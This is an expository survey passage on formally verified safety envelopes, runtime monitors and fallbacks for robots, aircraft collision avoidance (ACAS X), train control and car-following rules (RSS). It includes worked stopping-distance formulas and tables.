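Many factories and water plants use programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs. Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, translate the controller part of a hybrid program into Structured Text, a common language for these machines. For the train, the result would be roughly:

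```
IF guard THEN a := A; ELSE a := -B; END_IF;
```

Of the two actions, the translated program always runs the guarded one when its guard is true, so this train accelerates whenever it is allowed to. To have a learner choose instead, engineers could pass its action in as an input and put the controller monitor in the condition.

Garcia and colleagues prove that every run of the translated program is a run of the original controller, so the safety proof also applies to the translated program. Their proof treats the controller's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. They suggest interval arithmetic to close this gap and leave plant monitors to future work. The theorem also assumes that nothing interrupts the program, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns Structured Text into machine code.

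HyPLC also translates in the other direction, which makes it useful for plants that are already running. In a water treatment testbed, engineers had experimented to find the water levels at which valves should open and close. Garcia and colleagues translated the existing program and added differential equations for the tanks, so they could then look for a formula for the safe levels.

*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) presents a tool that translates timed automata, which are models with discrete states and clocks, into Go programs. The tool takes automata verified in the model checker UPPAAL and adds monitors for their timing conditions. In an industrial case study, the monitors detected timing violations caused by older, unverified components. Such a monitor could catch a late braking command, a fault that VeriPhy detects only after the delay. But a timed automaton has no equations for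 position and speed, so a separate proof would have to establish how much delay is allowed. The generated program also depends on Go's compiler and memory management, which lack a correctness proof like CakeML's.

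## Ground robots and aircraft

Monitors, fallbacks and code generation work much the same way on every machine, but each machine needs its own envelope. Researchers have used differential dynamic logic to verify envelopes for robots that drive among moving obstacles and for aircraft that must keep clear of each other. None of the studies below put a learned controller inside its envelope. The work on ACAS X comes closest, since this collision avoidance system takes its advice from a table that a computer optimised in advance.

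### Collisions that a robot can and cannot prevent

A robot can guarantee that it never hits a wall, but it can't guarantee that nothing ever hits it. If it is standing in a corner and a forklift drives into it, its software could not have prevented the collision. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, therefore distinguish several safety properties. For a robot at position p with speed v and an obstacle at position o, the two simplest are:

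```
Static safety:    ‖p − o‖ > 0
Passive safety:   v ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0
```

Static safety means the robot never collides, and its proof assumes obstacles don't move. Passive safety means the robot never collides while it is moving. If everything that moves in an area satisfies passive safety, no collisions occur, since every collision involves at least one moving object.

Passive safety still allows a robot to stop right in front of a cyclist who has no room left to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out by requiring the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to stop too. If the obstacle doesn't brake, the collision counts as the obstacle's fault. The proof needs a diamond modality as well as a box modality because it must show that after every run of the robot's program, the obstacle has at least one run in which it stops without a collision.

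Mitsch and colleagues add a fourth property for robots that can't see in all directions. Such a robot is responsible only for obstacles in its field of view. It must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, because an obstacle may be just outside it.

In the model, the robot drives forwards along circular arcs and can choose a new arc and acceleration at least once every T seconds. Obstacles may move in any direction and change direction at any time, but their speed never exceeds a known bound V. The model represents the robot's heading by a unit vector that rotates according to a differential equation. This keeps sines and cosines out of the proof, so it stays within arithmetic that a computer can decide.

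### The distance a robot has to keep

For passive safety, the robot may accelerate or choose a new arc if the following condition holds, written here with the symbols from the train example:

```
‖p − o‖  >  v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)  +  V(T + (v + AT)/B)
```

The first two terms are the train's guard, rearranged. The last term is the distance the obstacle can cover before the robot stops. The robot may accelerate for up to T seconds and then brake for up to (v + AT)/B seconds. Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's stopping distance, V²/(2b) + τV, where b is the obstacle's braking rate and τ is its reaction time.

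The table gives the required distances for a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A = B = 1 m/s² and T = 0.05 s. The obstacle brakes at 1 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s.

| Top speed of obstacles | Passive safety | Passive friendly safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.15 m | 1.53 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.70 m | 2.70 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.80 m | 5.80 m |

For passive safety, the distance grows in proportion to the obstacle's speed. It grows faster for passive friendly safety, because the obstacle's braking distance depends on the square of its speed.

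Allowing for moving obstacles greatly reduces the permitted speed indoors. According to Mitsch and colleagues, the same robot may drive at up to 1.48 m/s in a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away if nothing else moves, but only 0.77 m/s if obstacles may move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the limit falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A robot with A = B = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s could not set off in that doorway if obstacles may move at 2 m/s, because it would need 0.42 m of clearance to start.

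Sensor errors increase the required distance, as they do for the train. An error in the measured speed adds more distance when obstacles move, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and the obstacles have more time to approach. For the robot in the table, a speed error of 0.1 m/s adds 11.5 cm if obstacles are stationary and 21.5 cm if they move at 1 m/s. If the motors and brakes may lose up to half their effect, for example on slippery ground, the required distance for obstacles moving at 1 m/s grows from 1.70 m to 3.30 m.

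The condition is stricter than necessary because the proof shows only that the robot stays inside a square around its starting point, with a half-width equal to the distance travelled, and ignores the arc it follows. The distance to an obstacle is therefore the larger of the two coordinate differences, so an obstacle 2 m away on the diagonal counts as 1.41 m away. A robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 m never gets more than 0.64 m from its starting point, but the square's half-width grows by 4 m every second. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a refined version that permits an arc if the obstacle can't reach it before the robot stops.

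The fallback is full braking, which the envelope always permits. The robot doesn't even have to measure the obstacle's position first.

Mitsch and colleagues carried out the proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and 85% of the proof steps were automatic. They supplied the invariants by hand, and most of their other manual steps simplified arithmetic. They also proved that a robot under such a controller can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at a minimum speed, since a parked one could block the intersection forever. They derived a controller monitor from the passive safety model but reported no tests on a robot or in a simulator.

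### Following a path at a safe speed

Obstacles that move freely can box a robot in, so a proof of obstacle avoidance can't guarantee that the robot will reach its destination. Bohrer and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of waypoint following by leaving obstacles to a separate route planner, which supplies waypoints, each with a curvature k and a speed range from vl to vh. The envelope ensures that the vehicle stays close to the planned path and reaches each waypoint at a permitted speed. Avoiding collisions then depends on the planner choosing safe waypoints, which the proof does not cover.

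The model uses coordinates fixed to the vehicle, so the waypoint (x, y) moves towards it:

```
x′ = v(ky − 1),   y′ = −vkx,   v′ = a

Safe  ≡  ‖(x, y)‖ ≤ ε  →  vl ≤ v ≤ vh
```

The tolerance ε is the radius within which the vehicle counts as having reached the waypoint. It also widens the path into a curved strip, which allows for imperfect steering. If the vehicle is above the upper speed limit, or would be after the next cycle, it needs enough distance to slow down. On a straight path, the condition is:

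```
vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B) + ε  ≤  distance to the waypoint
```

This is the same guard as the train's, except that the vehicle only has to slow to vh, not stop. On a bend, every term before ε is multiplied by (1 + |k|ε)², because the path along the inside of the strip is shorter. With B = 5 m/s², T = 0.1 s and ε = 1 m, a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s towards a waypoint with a limit of 10 m/s needs 33 m on a straight road and 33.6 m on a bend with a radius of 100 m.

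A similar condition ensures that the vehicle can reach the minimum speed in time. The fallback is full braking, which can violate this condition near a waypoint with a positive minimum speed. A plan that may need an emergency stop should therefore set the minimum speed to zero.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and about 54,000 automatic steps. Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the vehicle can always reach its current waypoint if it is still moving and hasn't passed the waypoint. This rules out an envelope that is safe only because it leaves the vehicle stuck. The second proof took 589 manual interactions and about 226,000 automatic steps. Both theorems, like the one for the train, hold for all values of the constants, which here include ε.

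The alarm rates in the previous section come from tests of this envelope in the car simulator AirSim, and they depend partly on speed. On the track with medium turns, Bohrer and colleagues ran the same kind of controller at average speeds of 6.3 and 12.6 m/s. The controller monitor's condition failed less than 0.2% of the time at both speeds, while the model monitor's failure rate rose from 8% to 14%. On tight turns, raising the speed from 4.0 to 4.7 m/s increased the controller monitor's failure rate from 1.0% to 4.7% and the model monitor's from 4% to 11%. The envelope therefore allowed ordinary driving, but the simple model became less accurate at higher speeds on these tracks.

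The simulator did not add sensor errors, so the 1 m tolerance only had to cover differences between the model's physics and the simulator's. VeriPhy's tests on a real robot used the simpler straight-line model.

### Aircraft that cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a manoeuvre that stays safe throughout an encounter with another aircraft. ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other. It advises only on climbing and descending. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) determines when each advisory is certain to prevent a near mid-air collision.

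In their basic model, two aircraft fly towards each other in a straight line. The horizontal distance r shrinks at a constant closing speed s. The other aircraft, called the intruder, is at height h relative to the pilot's own aircraft, which climbs at speed v relative to it. For an advisory to climb, the motion is:

```
r′ = −s,   h′ = −v,   v′ = a    &    v ≥ vlo ∨ a ≥ alo
```

The domain describes a pilot who obeys. Either the aircraft has reached the advised climb rate vlo, or it is accelerating upwards at alo or more, usually a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, g. The pilot may also climb faster than advised. For the safe region, it is enough to consider the slowest climb that still complies, because every other one takes the aircraft at least as high:

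```
climb(t)  =  vt + alo·t²/2                    until the climb rate reaches vlo
climb(t)  =  vlo·t − (vlo − v)²/(2alo)        after that

SafeRegion  ≡  ∀t ≥ 0 ( |r − st| > 500 ft  ∨  climb(t) − h > 100 ft )
```

At every future moment, the two aircraft must be far enough apart horizontally, or the pilot's aircraft must be far enough above the intruder. For advisories to descend, the vertical condition is that the pilot's aircraft must be far enough below the intruder.

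The envelope permits ACAS X to issue any advisory that passes this test, and always permits it to keep the current one. Keeping the current advisory has the same role as braking on the train. It needs no guard because the advisory was safe for all future time when ACAS X issued it, and the pilot has obeyed it since.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 250 m/s. ACAS X advises one to climb at 1,500 ft/min (7.6 m/s) or more. That aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach this rate and another 2.4 seconds to get 100 ft above the other. It needs these roughly 5.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls to 500 ft, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft are still more than about 1.5 km apart.

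### The pilot's delay

No pilot responds instantly. ACAS X allows up to 5 seconds for most advisories and 3 seconds for those that strengthen an earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues include this delay in a second model, which also lets the aircraft accelerate the wrong way before the pilot responds, typically at up to g/2. This changes the example considerably:

| Before the pilot responds | Time needed | Distance needed at 250 m/s |
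|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.6 s | 1.5 km |
| Level flight for 5 s | 10.6 s | 2.8 km |
| Downward acceleration at g/2 for 5 s | 44.7 s | 11.3 km |

In the last case, the aircraft is descending at 24.5 m/s when the pilot begins to obey. It then accelerates upward at g/4 and takes 13 seconds to reach the advised climb, by which time it is 172 m below its original height.

ACAS X can safely withhold an advisory only if one issued at the next opportunity, and followed after the full pilot delay, would still keep the aircraft safely apart. The train's guard similarly uses the full cycle time T because the controller may not act again until the cycle ends.

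### Comparing the safe regions with the lookup table

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. The scores are based on expected future outcomes, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The designers therefore optimized the table for the same kind of objective as a reinforcement learning policy, but they computed it from a model instead of training it by trial and error.

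The table divides the possible situations into over 29 million regions, too many to include in a hybrid program, so Jeannin and colleagues left it out of the proof and compared its advice with the safe regions afterwards. Evaluating a condition containing "for all t" that often would be too slow. They therefore worked out an equivalent set of inequalities without the quantifier, divided into six cases, and proved the equivalence in KeYmaera X. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this step as an example of a more general method for changing a verified model and carrying its safety proof over to the new version.

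The comparison confirmed some of the table's advice and found situations where the advice conflicted with the safety theorem. The developers of ACAS X regarded many of the first counterexamples as false alarms. The system often begins with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", which may keep the aircraft apart for only a few seconds, and issues a stronger one if the danger remains. This strategy fails a test that requires the first advisory to be safe forever, even though it may avoid both the collision and an unnecessary manoeuvre.

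Jeannin and colleagues therefore introduced the weaker notion of a "safeable" advisory, which is either already safe or can still be made safe by a later one. This is harder to calculate because the second advisory may reverse the first. If the pilot is told to climb and then to descend, a fast initial climb can be dangerous, so the model also needs upper limits on vertical acceleration and climb rate, typically g/2 and 10,000 ft/min. They report that this analysis revealed unexpected behaviour that mattered in practice, especially for the mild advisories. Their test is sufficient but not necessary, so an advisory that fails it may still be safe and needs closer examination.

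This was a comparison with one core component of the version of ACAS X then under development, and it involved no test flights.

### An intruder that also manoeuvres

The earlier proofs assume that the intruder flies straight at a constant vertical speed. In a real encounter, the intruder's pilot may also react, and the two pilots' reactions together can increase the risk of collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, therefore model the encounter as a game, which the pilot of the other aircraft wins by avoiding a near collision whatever the intruder does. The proof needs to show only that this pilot has one choice that works against all the intruder's choices, whereas a proof with an ordinary box modality would have to cover every acceleration the pilot might choose, including foolish ones.

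In the version with vertical manoeuvres, the pilot's acceleration is ao and the intruder's is ai, which may be anything between −c and c:

```
v′ = ao − ai
amax ≥ alo + c
```

ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The pilot therefore has to choose ao first and keep to it, while the intruder may change ai at any time. The second line gives the acceleration the pilot's aircraft must be capable of. For a climb, the winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at alo + c until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate relative to the intruder, then at c. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, the relative acceleration is at least alo until that rate is reached, so the old safe region still applies. If alo and c are both g/4, the pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate at g/2.

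Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy can guarantee safety if the intruder aircraft is strictly more manoeuvrable. A ground robot doesn't face this limit under passive safety, which only requires it to have stopped before any collision, however fast the obstacle can turn or accelerate. An aircraft can't meet its safety requirement by stopping, so its proof has to bound the other aircraft's actions until the two have passed.

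The researchers proved the strategy in KeYmaera X, along with further models for an intruder that changes its horizontal course, for guarantees over a limited time and for sequences of advisories. The vertical model limits acceleration but not vertical speed, so the strategy can require a climb rate that an airliner cannot reach. Accelerating upwards at g/4 for 20 seconds raises the climb rate by 49 m/s, or nearly 10,000 ft/min, whereas vertical speeds in a typical encounter stay below 5,000 ft/min. The model also assumes that the pilot responds at once, so it would need both a vertical speed limit and a response delay before its result could be applied to a real cockpit.

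## Trains and cars

Unlike an aircraft, a train or car can stop, so full braking is the fallback in all the studies below. The stopping distance is hard to calculate when braking force builds up slowly, the track slopes or the vehicle ahead is also braking. All the controllers in these studies are hand-designed. Only the cruise-control experiments and the neural highway study described earlier ran learned controllers within this kind of safety envelope.

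### The European Train Control System

The European Train Control System is a standard for keeping trains apart. At its level 3, a radio block controller beside the track tells each train how far it may go, and extends this limit, called the movement authority, as the train ahead moves on. If every train stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap, trains can't collide. It is therefore enough to prove that one train obeys its authority, which Platzer and Quesel (2009) did in *European Train Control System*.

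An authority consists of a point e, a speed limit d that applies beyond e, and a recommended speed. The safety property is x ≥ e → v ≤ d, so a limit of zero makes e a stopping point. A train below the recommended speed may choose any acceleration between −B and A, and a train above it may not speed up. An automatic protection system brakes fully once the distance to e is no more than:

```
(v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)
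```

With d = 0, this is the guard from the running example, rearranged, and it gives the same 130.75 m at 20 m/s. If the train only has to slow to 10 m/s, the distance falls to 105.75 m.

The official specification does not state this condition. Platzer and Quesel started from a model that left the braking point open and used the prover to find which values make the train safe. They also proved that the condition is exact, so if a protection system brakes any later, the train can break the limit in at least one run.

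The radio block controller needs an envelope as well, because it could demand something physically impossible. It may replace an authority (e₀, d₀) with (e, d) only if:

```
d₀² − d² ≤ 2B(e − e₀)
```

For example, if a train may pass e₀ at 20 m/s, a new stopping point must lie at least 100 m beyond e₀. The condition doesn't depend on the train's position or speed, so it works even when radio messages with that information get lost. It also prevents the controller from ever moving a stopping point closer. If an obstacle appears within the authority, the controller can send an emergency message that makes the train brake fully, but the proof guarantees only that the train stops before the old end point.

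An envelope could satisfy all these requirements by keeping trains stationary. Platzer and Quesel therefore also proved that a train can reach any point on the track if the radio block controller extends the train's movement authority far enough.

Further proofs cover a bounded disturbance of the acceleration and a proportional-integral controller, a standard speed regulator that reacts to the current and accumulated past error. KeYmaera proved the basic safety claim without manual interaction in about four minutes. The version with the proportional-integral controller took 16 manual interactions and eight and a half minutes of computing. Platzer and Quesel report no simulations or test runs.

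### Freight trains with air brakes

The models so far assume that the brakes reach full force at once. On a freight train, the air brakes engage as a change of pressure travels along a pipe through the cars. This takes about 24 seconds on a 10-car train and 107 seconds on a 100-car train, according to the formula that the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) uses.

Mitsch, Gario and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, worked with Siemens on two models of this delay. The simpler one assumes that the brakes do nothing for τ seconds and then act at full force. This adds one term to the guard, (v + AT)τ, the distance the train covers while it waits. The other model follows the FRA and lets the force grow evenly over the τ seconds. With w = v + AT for the speed after one cycle of acceleration, the guard then requires:

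```
vT + AT²/2 + w²/(2B) + wτ/2 − Bτ²/24
```

This version applies if w is at least Bτ/2. A slower train stops before its brakes reach full force, after travelling (2/3)w√(2wτ/B) metres.

If the brakes of the train in the running example took 10 seconds to build up, the distance it needs before it may accelerate at 20 m/s would depend heavily on the model:

| Braking force | Distance needed |
|---|---|
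| Full at once | 130.75 m |
| Grows evenly over 10 s | 227.4 m |
| None for 10 s, then full | 340.75 m |

Both models are safe for a real train whose brakes build up gradually, but the cruder one makes it stop too soon. The FRA's goal is for trains to stop no more than 152 m short of the limit from speeds under 30 mph (48 km/h), and no more than 305 m short from higher speeds. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how much extra distance the cruder model demands of loaded trains:

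| Cars | At 10 mph (16 km/h) | At 60 mph (97 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 m | 327 m |
| 40 | 127 m | 690 m |
| 100 | 302 m | 1,501 m |

At 60 mph, this extra distance alone exceeds the goal for every train in the table. The longest train would start braking nearly a minute earlier than the more accurate model requires.

The guard calculates the stopping distance from the train's current speed, even if the train is already braking gently and will be slower at the end of the cycle. KeYmaera X found a counterexample to the plausible alternative of using that lower speed, because the train needs more room at the higher speeds it passes through first.

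Mitsch and colleagues proved both controllers safe. The proof took about 36,000 steps for the cruder model and about 60,000 for the other, which also needed more manual work on the arithmetic. For the cruder model, they also proved a limit on how early the train stops. If it brakes only when it has to, it stops no further from e than the guard's allowance for the control cycle and the brake delay. With a 10-second delay, that allowance is 240.75 m for the train in the running example at 20 m/s. The models assume flat track, and the tests were simulations and calculations.

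### Slopes, curves and air resistance

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, extended the proof to all the forces in the FRA's model:

```
v′ = a + air + slope(x) + curve(x) + drag(v)
```

Here *a* is the acceleration from the locomotive, which can also brake, and *air* is the effect of the air brakes. Curves and drag only slow the train, but a downhill slope pushes it forward.

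The proof has to hold for every railway, so it treats slope(x) as an unknown function whose effect never exceeds S. The simplest envelope assumes the steepest descent everywhere, replacing A with A + S and B with B − S in the guard. If S is 0.1 m/s², which corresponds to a slope of about 1 in 100, the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 130.75 m to 137.7 m. This envelope ignores drag and the air brakes, which both help the train stop.

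Kabra and colleagues then relaxed the envelope in steps. The train has a map while it is running, so it knows the slope at its current position, and slopes change by at most some amount k per metre. To work out how steep the track can get within one cycle, the software must know how far the train will travel, but that depends on the slope. The proof breaks this circle by starting from a crude upper limit on the speed:

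```
u = v + (A + S)T
slope during the cycle ≤ min(S, slope(x) + k·u·T)
```

On level track with k = 0.001, this saves the train in the running example less than a metre, because the braking part of the guard still assumes the steepest slope all the way. Feng and colleagues' envelope for an unknown slope uses local information for the braking distance too.

The proof for the air brakes covers three cases: the brakes are already at full force, they will reach full force before the train stops, or the train will stop first. The equation with drag has no usable solution, so the software calculates the speed after one cycle as if drag stayed at its current value. Drag increases as the train speeds up, so this calculation overestimates the speed, which is safe. The overestimate is not guaranteed if drag is already strong enough to slow the train, so the envelope then uses the formula without drag.

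The published guard for the slope has a minus sign before the braking distance where the other guards have a plus. This is presumably a misprint, but copying it into code would let the train accelerate far too close to e.

Kabra and colleagues carried out the proofs in KeYmaera X with general symbols for the forces, then substituted the FRA's formulas without having to prove everything again. They don't give the number of proof steps. The accelerating case was harder, and its inner loop needed an invariant made of 14 formulas.

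### Comparison with an existing braking algorithm

Kabra and colleagues compared their controller in simulation with a braking algorithm published for the FRA in 2009. The older algorithm predicts the stopping distance by simulating the train in small time steps, then adds a large safety margin to cover errors. In one test, a loaded train of about 75 cars enters a shallow valley at 60 mph. In another, it crosses a hilltop with slopes of 3%.

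| Controller | Valley | Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithm with safety margin | stops 616 m short | stops 469 m short |
| Older algorithm without safety margin | passes e by 2.7 m | passes e by 4.3 m |
| Verified controller | stops 101 m short | stops 161 m short |

In the valley, the verified controller started braking 536 m later than the older algorithm with its margin, which avoided about 20 seconds of early braking. The ModelPlex controller monitor also detected the error in the version without a margin. It raised an alarm at the point where the verified controller would have braked, and full braking at that moment would have kept the train from passing e.

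The researchers picked this end point because it was difficult. They had tried 400 end points in the valley, and the older algorithm's prediction was too short for 19 of them. The proof assumes that the locomotives alone can hold the train on the steepest slope. The locomotives in the hilltop test were too weak to do this, so the proof doesn't cover that result.

The comparison probably overstates the performance of the verified controller, because the simulated train had exactly the weight and brake force that the controller assumed. Real trains vary, and the FRA's safety goal is that a train stays within its limit with a probability of 99.9995%. If the weight or brake force is uncertain, the verified controller has to use worst-case values, and it will stop further from e.

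*Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a short account of the project, reports that the system never let the train pass the end of its authority in any scenario the researchers checked. It also acknowledges gaps between the research and what industry would find useful.

### Any number of cars

A train has the track to itself as far as e, but a car follows another vehicle that can brake at any moment. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved that any number of cars can share a road without collisions if each has a suitable cruise controller. They used an extension of differential dynamic logic in which one formula can refer to all cars at once.

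For a rear car at x₁ and a front car at x₂, a condition of this kind is:

```
x₁ + v₁²/(2Bmin)  <  x₂ + v₂²/(2Bmax)
```

Every car can brake at Bmin or more, and no car brakes harder than Bmax. The left side is the furthest point at which the rear car stops if it brakes now, and the right side is the nearest point at which the front car can stop.

Checking neighbouring cars is enough. If the condition holds between cars 1 and 2 and between cars 2 and 3, it also holds between cars 1 and 3, because car 2's nearest stopping point can't lie beyond its furthest one. A car that changes lanes gets new neighbours, so it may enter a gap only if the distances to the cars ahead and behind are both safe. The result depends on every car following these rules.

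### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* proves the rules for cars in the same lane. In the model, a car may drive freely while its distance to the car in front is at least:

```
v₁T + AT²/2 + (v₁ + AT)²/(2Bmin) − v₂²/(2Bmax)
```

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. If the cars are closer than the required distance, the rear car must carry out the "proper response", which is to brake at Bmin or more. The front car may do anything except brake harder than Bmax. The paper prints the second term as A/2, without T², which is presumably another misprint. Tests with a reaction time of one second would not reveal it, because T² is then 1.

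The loop invariant is essentially the condition for neighbouring cars given above. The prover could in principle have finished the arithmetic alone, but the formulas were too complicated, so the researchers split them into smaller lemmas. They also proved that the distance is the shortest safe one. If the cars start any closer, they collide in at least one run.

When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both have to brake. With A = 2 m/s², Bmin = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, two cars at 20 m/s must begin to respond while they are at least 138.8 m apart. If one car accelerates during its one-second reaction time and then brakes, but the other continues at 20 m/s without reacting, they collide after about 3.8 seconds at a closing speed of about 28 m/s (100 km/h). The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both drivers respond.

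The proof also leaves out lane changes. A car has to stop before it can reverse along the lane, so the researchers could treat forward and backward motion separately. But it can switch between moving left and right without stopping, and they leave that case to future work.

### Refinement and tests

The RSS envelope is nondeterministic, so it cannot be run directly. The researchers therefore wrote a deterministic controller that uses a fixed acceleration during free driving, and proved that it refines the envelope. This means that every state the controller can reach is also reachable under the envelope, so the controller inherits the safety proof. Another theorem covers the translation into Python, assuming exact real arithmetic.

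The Python version makes it possible to test controllers and models that nobody has proved yet. The monitors serve as test oracles, which means they decide whether a test run has passed. A collision shows that something is wrong, and the monitor helps locate the fault:

- If the monitor raised an alarm before the collision, the controller did something the model forbids.
- If it raised no alarm, the model permitted the actions that led to the collision, so the model itself is faulty.

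In one test, a deliberately faulty rear car kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor identified the condition the car had violated, and braking at the alarm would have prevented the collision. Another test compared reaction times of 1 and 6 seconds for two approaching cars. With the 6-second reaction time, the cars had to start braking earlier and stopped much further apart.

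These tests demonstrate the method on a few hand-picked scenarios and give no statistics. The researchers note that finding less obvious faults would require an extensive search.

### When the car in front brakes harder than assumed

The bound Bmax matters more than any other assumption in these proofs, because the rear car has no control over it. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2 m/s², Bmin = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for one second and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it covers 133.4 m before it stops. The designers can subtract the distance that the front car covers while braking:

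| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap required | In seconds at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 58.4 m | 1.9 |
| 8 m/s² | 77.2 m | 2.6 |
| 10 m/s² | 88.4 m | 2.9 |
| Stops on the spot | 133.4 m | 4.4 |

If the designers assume the front car brakes at 8 m/s², but it has good tyres on a dry road and brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 45 m instead of 56.25 m. The rear car then has 11.25 m too little room to stop and hits the stationary car at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h). The rear car stayed within the envelope throughout, and a controller monitor would have accepted all its decisions.

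A model monitor could help here. After one second, the front car has slowed by 10 m/s instead of the 8 m/s the model allows, so the monitor raises an alarm. The rear car can still avoid the collision if it brakes at about 5.6 m/s² or more from then on. Bmin is only the guaranteed minimum, so the car can probably brake this hard on a dry road. But a fallback that brakes at exactly Bmin would not prevent the collision.

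No bound on the front car's braking covers the case where it hits an obstacle and stops almost at once. The rear car would then crash into it at about 23.7 m/s (85 km/h), even though it had kept the required 77.2 m gap. Designers could require the full 133.4 m gap, but then each car would need more than four seconds of empty road ahead, and in dense traffic other drivers would move into the space.

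A car that cuts in can break the invariant without braking. For example, it might move in 20 m ahead at 30 m/s, when the earlier highway example required a gap of 33.75 m. The rear car should then brake until the invariant holds again. Until then, its safety depends on the driver in front not braking hard.
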